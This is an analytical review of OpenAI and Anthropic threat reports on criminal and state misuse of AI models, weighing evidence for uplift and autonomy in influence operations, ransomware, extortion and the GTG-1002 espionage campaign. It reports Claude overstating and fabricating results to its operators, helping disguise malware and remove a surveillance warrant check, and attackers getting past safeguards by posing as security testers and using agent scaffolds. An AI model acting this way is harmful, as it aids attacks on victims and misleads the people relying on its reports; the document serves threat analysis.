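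OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads rather than how much AI contributed to it. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, a Category 3 operation shows some sign of reaching real audiences, and a Category 4 operation gets its material into mainstream media.

| Operation | OpenAI report | Main use of the models | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
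| Tech and Tariffs (China) | June 2026 | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
| High Five (Philippines) | June 2025 | Thousands of short comments | 2 |
| Nine—emdash Line (China) | October 2025 | Social media posts in bulk | 2 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | August 2026 | Posts promoting a website | Low 3 |
| Fish Food (Russia) | February 2026 | Posts in several languages | High 3 |
| No Bell (Russia) | February 2026 | Long articles and posts | Low 4 |
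| Dark Clark (Russia) | October 2026 | Internal reports | 5 |

The models' writing does not seem to have determined how far an operation reached. High Five filled comment sections with generated text, and hardly anyone responded. Dark Clark reached Category 5 but used the models mainly for paperwork.

Fish Food is the closest thing to an experiment. An operator generated seven English-language posts with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular received 57 views on an account with 827. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the wording of the posts differed. But the same model wrote both from the same instructions, so the difference in followers is a much more plausible explanation than the wording for a more than 2,600-fold gap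 in views.

OpenAI had made this argument early in the series, when it reported in May 2024 that none of the five influence operations it had just exposed had significantly increased its audience because of OpenAI's services. Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help with volume and translation but did not solve the main problem of getting the content in front of people in a credible way.

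Operators can also inflate engagement figures. One campaign before Ghana's 2024 election generated comments in sets of 30 and added them to its own Instagram posts, many of which then showed 30 to 32 comments. OpenAI estimated that real people had written at most two of the comments on each of those posts.

Distribution often depended on assets that had little to do with AI. The campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT only for isolated promotional posts.

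In October 2026 OpenAI described the Russian operation Dark Clark and an Iranian one it called Bogus Bylines. The Russian operators worked in Latin America through a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. In most cases, though, OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign content (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). They mainly used the models to write reports to an unknown superior.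 According to Bot Mutiny, Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

A low rating is equally uninformative about the model, since good writing posted by an account without followers will reach almost nobody. Acceptance by editors is somewhat better evidence of quality. In Bogus Bylines, the operators placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that they had used ChatGPT to improve long articles and prepare pitches. The articles were evidently good enough for some small and midsize publications, but nobody knows how many of them those editors would have accepted without ChatGPT's improvements.

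### What the modest results can mean

The hacking cases would look much the same whether OpenAI's models were weak or the users asked for little. If the models had been the main obstacle, investigators should have seen users attempt harder tasks and fail. There are a few hints of this, such as a user who wanted to know who funded an account critical of the Chinese government and got only public information that did not answer the question. Far more often, users asked for a translation, a script or a bug fix, all of which the models could plausibly provide. But OpenAI seldom reported whether the code worked, so its accounts may leave out some failures.

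How little users asked of the models explains more of the record, especially on autonomy. The two Russian-speaking malware developers and the Chinese-speaking phishing group used ChatGPT as an assistant that returned text and code. A model can't show skill at running an attack if its user only asks it to fix part of a program. Even experts' difficult technical questions may test a model's knowledge without testing whether it can plan and act over many steps.

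Early bans probably matter in only some cases. OpenAI caught ScopeCreep in its early stages, and a Chinese commenting operation in June 2025 was also at an early stage. But the October malware developer returned to the same code over many conversations, which suggested continuing work. That developer had time to ask for more ambitious help, although the models' refusals limited the help available.

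OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish and how to describe them. A finding of little new ability is convenient for a company that sells the models, though that doesn't make it wrong. More seriously, the October 2025 report refers to "our models" without naming the version used in each case, so readers can't check the cases against the pre-release results for the same model, as they roughly could with GPT-4 in 2024.

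The cases therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one OpenAI drew. They are good evidence that the actors it caught mostly used AI to speed up familiar work, but they only weakly suggest that its models could not have done more for them.

### No intrusion case in 2026

None of OpenAI's four threat reports from February to October 2026 describes an intrusion. The closest thing to hacking is a mention of breaking into dissidents' livestreams, in the status reports of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI did not suggest that ChatGPT played any part in this. In June, OpenAI described operators who wanted code to automate their social media accounts, but they wanted it to post comments, not to break into networks.

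Lack of interest among attackers probably doesn't explain the gap, since Anthropic reported intrusions carried out with AI in the same period. Hackers may have moved to other models; in 2025, the Chinese-speaking phishing group had already asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek. OpenAI's safeguards may have turned others away. OpenAI may also have missed intruders, shared their cases privately or described them in other publications. The chance that OpenAI would detect and publish a given case is unknown, so the gap is weak evidence of how many such users there were.

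It is even weaker evidence of what the models could do. OpenAI last reported finding no novel offensive capability in hacking cases in October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The lack of a contradicting case in its later reports doesn't show that the finding still holds for its 2026 models.

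## Anthropic's 2025 cases: from assistance to execution

Anthropic's first threat-intelligence report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (dated March 2025 and published in April), mostly described the kind of help that OpenAI was also reporting. One actor used Claude to improve a tool for collecting leaked passwords to security cameras. A recruitment scammer used it to turn clumsy English into text that read like a native speaker's. A novice used it to progress from simple scripts to a malware builder with a graphical interface. Anthropic had not confirmed that any of the three used the results successfully against anyone.

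In a fourth case, a commercial influence service ran more than 100 fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Besides writing text, Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though nothing they posted went viral. Claude's choices were small, and Anthropic called such arrangements semi-autonomous.

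Part of the move from assistance to execution came from a new product, Claude Code, an agent that can write programs and run them on the user's computer. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that in March attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. Once they had Claude Code, they used it to produce scripts faster, and by September one group was using it to run attacks.

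### Data extortion through Claude Code

The first case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) concerns a criminal, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and then threatened to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin but were occasionally higher.

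Claude took part in every stage of the operation. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, collected passwords and helped the intruder move through networks in real time. When security software caught the intruder's malware, Claude suggested ways to disguise it. Claude also sorted the stolen records, studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote a separate ransom note for each victim. Anthropic says Claude made strategic decisions too, such as which data to take.

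The actor gave Claude a standing file of instructions with a cover story, preferred methods of attack and rules for ranking targets. The detailed attack methods suggest that the actor was probably already skilled, and Anthropic (2025) calls the actor a sophisticated cybercriminal in its summary of the case. Anthropic claims that Claude provided uplift in labour, by letting one person do work that would otherwise have needed a team. It gave no figures for how fast the same person had worked without AI.

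The figure of 17 organisations is also ambiguous. The full report describes them as potentially affected and the summary as targeted, but neither states how many the actor broke into or whether anyone paid. Anthropic's staff simulated the ransom notes and session summaries in the report, so readers can't use them to check what Claude produced.

Anthropic has also described the actor's role in two ways. In August, Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In November, contrasting the case with a newer one, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions could be true if Claude carried out each stage while a person told it what to do next. But Anthropic never published a count of the person's instructions, which would have shown how closely the person directed Claude.

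Another case in the August report shows that the number of attack stages a model helps with is a poor measure of its autonomy, because a model can help with a stage without carrying it out. A Chinese actor who attacked Vietnamese targets over nine months used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers and government databases. Yet Anthropic describes Claude as an assistant that gave advice, wrote code and analysed results.

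### Ransomware from a seller with basic skills

A UK-based actor that Anthropic calls GTG-5004 sold ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Claude wrote the difficult parts, including the encryption and the functions that hide the program from security software and stop victims from restoring their files. The seller kept asking for improvements, and the product became more advanced. The seller advertised on criminal forums from at least January 2025, offering packages for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic analysed the ransomware and judged it capable, but did not identify a buyer or a victim.

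Anthropic says the seller appeared unable to build or repair the core components without Claude. That would be a large uplift, since the seller would otherwise have had no working ransomware. But the report contains no examples of the seller's requests, so readers have to trust the investigators' interpretation of them. Heavy use of a model doesn't prove dependence, because a programmer who could write the encryption alone but wanted to save a few days might leave a similar log. Better evidence would be a record of the seller trying to fix a fault alone, failing, and coming back to Claude.

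The same report includes such a skilled user, a Russian-speaking developer with strong knowledge of Windows who also relied heavily on Claude to write malware. This case has some evidence from outside the conversation. Samples were uploaded to VirusTotal from Russia, the UK and Ukraine within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic took this as a sign that the developer might already be using the malware. The uploads don't show whether it infected anyone, because people also upload files to check whether security products will detect them.

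### Technical jobs held by North Korean workers

OpenAI had already caught fraudulent job applicants who used its models in interviews and apparently at work, but it could not tell how well they did. In August 2025, Anthropic made the much stronger claim that North Korean workers who could not write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude were passing interviews and keeping jobs at American technology companies. It relied on public reporting to say that some of these were Fortune 500 companies.

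Claude helped the workers invent careers, tailor résumés, answer interview questions and do the work once hired. About 61% of the activity was building the parts of websites and apps that users see, 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was work on servers. Anthropic judged that about 80% of the use was consistent with already having a job. The workers themselves kept up the false identities, dealt with colleagues and submitted the work.

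The evidence that the workers lacked skill is better here than in the ransomware case because Anthropic gives examples of their questions, though again in simulated form. They asked how to use Outlook, what a line of database connection code meant, and what a colleague meant by a smiley. A competent programmer who only wanted to save time would be unlikely to ask about the database line. The question about the smiley and another about picnics are evidence of weak English and unfamiliarity with office customs, not of poor programming ability.

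Even so, "complete dependency" is a strong conclusion for Anthropic to draw about a large number of accounts. Some may have belonged to beginners and others to trained engineers, and several people could have shared one. Anthropic also compared the workers with earlier ones, who had trained for years at elite North Korean universities. The comparison supports the idea that AI can replace some of that training only if the new workers had less of it, which Anthropic inferred from their questions.

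Keeping a job is an outside test of the output, since employers review code and dismiss people whose work fails, but it tests fairly ordinary abilities. By mid-2025 it was already clear that Claude could write the front end of a website. The case may therefore show high uplift for the workers while adding almost nothing to what pre-release evaluations had shown about the model.

### How the GTG-1002 campaign worked

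In Anthropic's next case, the model executed more of the work and the actor was much more capable. In mid-September 2025, one of the company's automated detection systems led staff to investigate a group of accounts. Over the next ten days they mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible and labelled it GTG-1002. The company published the case on 13 November in a full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a blog post of the same title.

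The group went after about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to Congress about the case in December. He said that most of the attempts had failed and that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

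The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the scaffold divided the attack into small technical jobs for separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and carried results from one session to the next. Claude relied mainly on open-source programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The scaffold connected Claude to these programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and concealing its overall purpose.

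Claude began by mapping a target's systems and listing possible weaknesses, often for several targets in parallel. It then wrote and tested code to exploit a weakness it had found. Once inside a network, it collected passwords and worked out which systems each one gave access to. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted data and sorted the findings by their value as intelligence. It kept detailed notes, which let operators resume after an interruption or hand the work to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the initial intrusion.

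Human operators chose the targets and approved the main transitions. Claude needed permission to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, to use stolen passwords to reach further systems, and to decide which data to take. According to the blog post, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The full report is inconsistent about the passwords. In one passage the operators authorise their use for moving through a network, while in another they only review the passwords and authorise access to particularly sensitive systems. If the second passage is right, Claude could have moved through much of a network without asking.

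In the report's example, the operator also approved exploitation only after Claude had written an exploit and tested whether it worked, so the operator controlled the break-in but not every hostile act that led up to it.

People also had to build the scaffold. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. That weakens Anthropic's conclusion that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind. GTG-1002 had the skill to build the scaffold, so its success shows little about groups that lack that skill. Those groups might be able to carry out such an attack if somebody gave them a finished scaffold.

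Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had shown Claude's hacking abilities improving quickly and that it had expected this to continue, but that it was struck by how quickly attackers had used them at scale. The November report does not name the version of Claude involved, so readers can't compare the case with a specific model's pre-release results.

### Results that Claude overstated or invented

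Claude often overstated its results. It said it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says these overstatements forced the operators to check all claimed results carefully, and calls them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's report says that Claude overstated findings "frequently" and fabricated data "occasionally", but it doesn't give the figures needed to judge how serious an obstacle these errors were. One false password in 20 would have been a nuisance, but if half were false, the operators could not have relied on anything Claude told them. The type of error matters too. A scaffold can test a password automatically and discard it if it fails, but a person has to read a supposedly secret document to find out that it is already on the internet.

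Investigators also can't assume that an action succeeded just because Claude's output in the logs reports success. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions it counted, but it has not explained how.

### Where the 80–90% comes from

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, which is the best-known number from the case. According to the full report, the company based this estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the activity reached thousands of requests, with several operations per second. Far more data went into Claude than came out as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for people to read.

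These observations are good evidence that nobody typed each request by hand, but weaker evidence of who decided what to do next. A scaffold with a fixed list of steps can also send several requests a second, and one that repeats every failed request would increase the volume without making the model any more autonomous. Anthropic had the logs, but a developer may find it hard to count the human messages when a scaffold sends both its own requests and the operator's.

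It is also unclear what the 80 to 90% is a percentage of, because Anthropic has described it in several ways.

| Where Anthropic gave the figure | What AI did 80–90% of |
|---|---|
| Full report, November 2025 | "All tactical work" |
| Blog post, November 2025 | "The campaign" |
| Graham's spoken testimony, December 2025 | Work that previously required humans |
| Graham's written testimony, December 2025 | The campaign's tasks |

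"Tactical work" excludes choosing the targets and perhaps building the scaffold, while "the campaign" seems to include both. A third category, work that previously required humans, excludes anything that scanners had already automated before language models existed.

The full report gives times for two examples, which allow a rough check. In the first, Claude found and exploited a weakness in one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude extracted a database in two to six hours, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The human share is the human time divided by the total, so two minutes of human time and 60 minutes of model time, for instance, give 2/62, or 3.2%.

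| Example | Shortest times for both | Longest times for both | Least human, most model time | Most human, least model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 3.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 4.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 14.3% |

If the operator's reviews were longer when the model's jobs were longer, people accounted for about 3 to 5% of the total time. The human share reaches the 10 to 20% that Anthropic estimated for "total effort" only if the longest review is paired with the shortest job. Measured by time, these examples suggest less human involvement than Anthropic's estimate does.

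Counting steps gives a different answer. For the first example, Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, so people took 12.5% of the steps. For the second, it lists nine and two, so people took 18%. Both results fall within Anthropic's range and fit Graham's description of the figure as a share of tasks. This may be a coincidence, since Anthropic has not said that it counted steps, and the percentages depend on how finely the work is divided. Splitting "scans target infrastructure" into ten separate scans would make the model look more autonomous even though it did the same work.

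The human share of a campaign depends on what is counted. If an operator made six decisions while Claude handled 1,000 requests, the human share measured by requests would be 0.6%. If only the decisions to choose a target, break in and take the data were counted, it would be 100%, because people would have made all of them.

Counting the time spent building the scaffold also makes a large difference to the human share of the work. If the group had run the first example on all 30 targets and the second on five victims, and every job had taken the longest time given, Claude would have worked for 150 hours and the operators for less than seven, or about 4% of the total. Adding a 40-hour week for one person to build the scaffold would raise the human share to about 24%. The real share could be much higher, because Klein called building the scaffold the most difficult part of the operation.

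Time is also an awkward measure of Claude's share of the work because its hours include waiting for scanners and databases to respond, so a slow network would make that share larger. An hour of Claude's time is also not equal to an hour of a hacker's. Klein and Graham tried to allow for this by estimating that the work would have taken a team of about ten people, and Graham described it as a ten-person team managed by one operator. This estimate of uplift is preliminary because nobody observed such a team doing the same job.

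The operators needed to check Claude's results, but the review times seem too short for that. Ten minutes is enough to approve a plan, but probably not to verify several hours of work by a model that often exaggerates. Either the operators checked less carefully than Anthropic suggests, or they did some of the checking at times the two examples leave out.

### The correction about speed

Anthropic edited the blog post on 14 November, the day after publishing it, to correct the claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version reads "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The only other change listed in the dated note was an extra link to the full report. Anthropic left the 80 to 90% estimate unchanged.

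At the corrected rate of three requests a second, 3,000 requests take about 17 minutes, while at the original rate they would take about a second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person working by hand, so the correction doesn't undermine Anthropic's argument that software was driving the requests. But it no longer suggests extraordinary power, since a simple script can send several requests a second. The original claim had already spread before the correction, and one press account in the AI Incident Database still contains it.

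### Missing technical details

Many security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file fingerprints that let an organisation check whether the same attacker has been in its network. Anthropic also did not name the open-source tools the attacker used. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing security products could already detect the techniques. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for another group it believed was using language models.

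Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. BleepingComputer said in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that its requests for technical information went unanswered.

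Private sharing can protect some possible victims, but it doesn't let outsiders check Anthropic's account. MITRE later added an entry on the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

Publishing the indicators would have helped show that the intrusions took place, but much less to show Claude's part in them, because an address or a file fingerprint doesn't reveal whether a person or a model chose the next step. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but asked for information more relevant to Claude's role. She wrote that outsiders still didn't know how often humans had intervened, where the model had hallucinated, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Graham's written testimony a month later added the estimate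 of a ten-person team, but no counts of interventions or errors.

### Autonomous or automated

The dispute over the word "autonomous" was partly about how much the scaffold had determined. An automated program follows steps that its author fixed in advance, whereas an autonomous one chooses its steps based on what it finds. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that many researchers compared AI's contribution to that of Metasploit, a hacking toolkit in use for decades. Such tools are useful but have not made attackers much more capable.

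Anthropic's full report describes Claude's role in two ways. In one passage, Claude breaks complex attacks into separate jobs. In another, it is an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose programmed logic tracked the attack and managed the move from one phase to the next. By the second description, the people who built that system did some of the planning that seemed to be Claude's.

Ordinary automation doesn't explain everything, though. Metasploit does not write new code to exploit a weakness it has just found, or read through a company's data and judge what a spy would want. If Anthropic's description of those steps is accurate, the model was making choices within each phase. The scaffold and the operators controlled most of the transitions between phases. "Partly autonomous" is a fair summary. The House Committee on Homeland Security similarly called the operation "AI-assisted,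 partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

Klein largely accepted the point. He told CyberScoop that the operation still needed a human operator and that this was why Anthropic had not called it fully automatic. Yet he had also told *The Wall Street Journal* that the attackers acted "literally with the click of a button", and the full report describes a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". These phrases are accurate for a single run of the finished scaffold but misleading about the whole operation.

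Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, questioned why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users had to put up with refusals, flattery and hallucinations. But the 80 to 90% figure is an estimate of Claude's share of the work, which included false passwords and failed break-ins. GTG-1002 probably had many of the same frustrations as other users, but it could tolerate them because it had a scaffold to keep Claude working and operators to check the results.

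Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Klein did not address that charge in his interview with CyberScoop.

### Few successes and a disputed motive

SC Media calculated that the group succeeded against 10 to 17% of its targets, if a handful means three to five. Ars Technica asked what use so much automation was if most attacks failed, and whether human hackers would have done better. Anthropic has not answered and may be unable to, because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations. The rate may understate what the attackers could have achieved, because Anthropic counted only intrusions it could validate and interrupted the campaign within weeks.

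A low success rate matters less if each attempt takes little of the operator's time. An operator who spends ten minutes on each of 30 targets has used five hours, so three successes would take less than two hours each. For espionage against large companies and governments, that would be a very good return, provided that the work of checking results and building the scaffold didn't outweigh it.

Anthropic and its critics agree about novelty more than the tone of the argument suggests. Beaumont said that the attackers had invented nothing new, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic claimed that Claude gave the attackers speed and scale. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that Claude gave attackers those advantages, but asked whether they were enough to make hackers choose language models over other forms of automation.

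SC Media also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group and that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution at the time. Klein and Graham later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, that its targets matched Chinese intelligence interests, and that its operators kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

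Saade found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested they might have wanted publicity. Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was among the best models available. If the attribution is wrong, the error would mainly affect the estimate of uplift, because a state group could perhaps have hired the ten people whose work Claude is supposed to have done, while a smaller group could not.

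## Anthropic's September 2026 cases: autonomous operations by small groups and individuals

GTG-1002 had to build the scaffold for its attacks, which took skill that most criminals lack. In September 2026, ten months after describing GTG-1002's campaign, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state espionage services to lone individuals. AI agents studied the targets, broke in and copied data, while people chose the victims and reviewed what the agents had taken. The Record quoted Anthropic's November 2025 warning that the method could spread quickly because the campaign relied on widely available tools.

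One good case per class is enough to support the claim, and there is only one for politically motivated hackers. Anthropic selected its cases for novelty, so they can't show how common this way of working is within any class. Anthropic also says that AI executed or orchestrated most of the operations it described, but selecting for novelty could produce that majority even if nearly all misuse consisted of people asking for help with phishing emails. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects.

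Apart from one case of illicit distillation, the cases also don't involve Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. In what appears to be that case, researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. They gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and a competitor's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. A Russian-speaking criminal actor, GTG-50020, attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never gained access. Since some malicious users clearly wanted the stronger models, the absence of these models from the hacking cases is evidence about access and safeguards. The cases don't show what an attacker could do with them.

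### Ready-made scaffolds

Anthropic says autonomous operations have spread partly because attackers can now download much of the scaffold that GTG-1002 had to build. One example is PentAGI, a free program that automates the work of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. According to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*, a lead agent receives a goal and coordinates three others, which look up known weaknesses, plan the attack and run the commands.

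Other investigators have found attackers using similar frameworks:

- Amazon described an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, who used Claude and DeepSeek to target a common brand of network security device, The Hacker News (2026) reports. The security firm Team Cymru then found a public attack framework running on a server that Amazon had linked to the attacker, as it explains in Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*.
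- A group with suspected links to China used two public frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google described automated reconnaissance and checks for weaknesses, but no successful break-in.
- By late October 2026, Google considered the problem common enough to publish advice for defenders, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on intrusions that attackers run with such frameworks.

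These findings make it very likely that public frameworks have spread among attackers, but they are weaker evidence that the frameworks caused the wider change. Anthropic says that several operations ran on public frameworks or versions of them, but names only two actors who used them, GTG-50020 and the hacktivist, GTG-50029. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 and the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 had their own workflows. Building a scaffold may also have become much easier. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who assembled a multi-agent system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions, and collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

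Claude itself also improved between September 2025 and August 2026. Without the exact model versions, readers can't tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from better scaffolds.

Attackers also used AI that somebody else was paying for. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model on a customer's account. A group of data thieves used one victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys make attackers harder to detect because their requests are mixed in with a legitimate customer's. An attacker who pays nothing can also let agents retry a task far more often than an evaluator with a fixed budget can, and larger budgets raised models' scores on several of the tests that McFadyen and colleagues ran.

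### Five operations compared

The table gives the results as Anthropic reports them. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a shared cloud service. A login token is data that keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies it may not need a password.

| Actor | Model's role | Human's role | Scale | Confirmed result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Built and repaired malware, ran phishing, carried out parts of intrusions, sorted stolen data | Chose each target, revised the agents' instructions | Over 20 organisations targeted | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
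| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Did nearly all the work in one theft, sped up others | Set general goals, extorted victims | Several clusters of operators, with thousands of organisations affected through one supplier | Over 2,100 token sets from more than 40 tenants in about 34 hours |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking team that included two students | Searched for software flaws, divided reconnaissance among agents, collected public documents | Built the workflows, read the results, joined in intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted | Student data from an education company; access to a retailer's live systems; citizen records from a government agency |
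| GTG-50029, one hacktivist | Ran reconnaissance through sub-agents, wrote attack code and a search engine for stolen data | Chose targets, directed the agents | 42 organisations targeted | Internal access to at least 14 |
| GTG-15001, dating-app studio in China | Helped build the apps, conversed as invented people | Wrote the standing instructions; paid workers made video calls | Over 4,700 personas in two weeks | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |

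The numbers are not comparable. "Targeted" includes organisations that appeared only in GTG-20006's plans or scans, although CyberScoop wrote in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" more than 20. The 2,100 token sets seem to have come from a single software provider that the thieves had already breached. If so, the number mostly reflects how many sessions that provider stored, and there were not 40 separate break-ins.

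GTG-50029, a hacktivist, gained access to 14 of 42 targets, or one in three, compared with a handful of about 30 for GTG-1002. But the hacktivist attacked political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, while GTG-1002 attacked large technology companies, banks and governments. Differences in the targets' defences could easily explain the gap in success rates.

Anthropic put the cases under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) went further, opening with individual hackers who sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Of the five operations, only the hacktivist's was clearly the work of one person. GTG-10007 was a team, although CyberScoop described it as two undergraduates. They were not beginners,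 since one member had also interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. GTG-20006, if Anthropic's attribution is right, belongs to one of the best-resourced espionage services in the world.

The hacktivist's own skill is unclear. Anthropic presents the case as one in which AI turned a low-level activist into an advanced threat, but does not say what this person could do before using AI. The hacktivist used a custom scanner to find exposed API keys. They may have been a capable programmer who wrote the scanner themselves, or a model may have written it for them.

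### How much the agents did alone

Anthropic arranges its cases along a scale of autonomy. At the low end, a user talks to Claude, which helps write malware, phishing pages or surveillance software. In the middle, Claude runs commands on victims' systems while a person makes each targeting decision, as in GTG-20006. At the high end, groups of agents work on several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision, as in GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029. Anthropic also mentions scheduled jobs that run with no human involvement.

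The scale works better for rating activities than actors. GTG-20006 is in the middle for its intrusions, but it also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage. In one GTG-50014 theft, agents did nearly all the work, while in another Claude helped a person understand a software company's systems and build tools for copying its data.

Scheduled jobs also show that the absence of a human is a poor measure of a model's autonomy. A program that renews a token every few hours needs no more judgement than one that backs up a computer every night. GTG-10007's search for software flaws required much more judgement. Its agents examined a product, suggested where a weakness might be, wrote code to test the idea on a copy in the group's laboratory, and revised the code when it failed. People designed this loop, but the agents had to decide what to try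 next based on what they had found.

The best public evidence of autonomy in the token theft is that it lasted 34 hours. One operator could not have stayed awake to approve every step. But several operators could have taken turns, and some of the time may have been spent waiting for data to download. As with GTG-1002, Anthropic published no count of human messages or corrections.

Anthropic cautions that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, especially which targets to attack, how to make money from the results and whether those results were any good. The cases are broadly consistent with this, but the division between human and automated decisions is becoming less clear. GTG-10007's reconnaissance agents began with a set of targets that reflected the group's interests, then added to it after each round based on what they had found. The workflow therefore increasingly determined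 which organisations the group would scan, although a person had decided what kind to look for.

In the dating fraud, software also handled much of the selling. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages and matches, and Claude's personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages to keep them talking. The studio had chosen the business model in advance, so nobody had to decide how to make money from each victim.

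### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic also cautions that more autonomous operations are not necessarily more harmful. A person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it reports, though Anthropic doesn't say which ones.

Two cases from elsewhere in the same report illustrate this point. GTG-10007 had 13 agents that ran on a schedule with no human in the loop, but they mostly downloaded public material such as military doctrine and contract notices. In Mali, a single subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude as an engineering assistant to build a surveillance platform that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The subscriber also had Claude remove a warrant requirement from one component. This use of Claude was at the low end of Anthropic's scale of autonomy, yet the platform could affect most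 of the country's population. Banning the account did not affect the platform, which was already running on local computers with local models.

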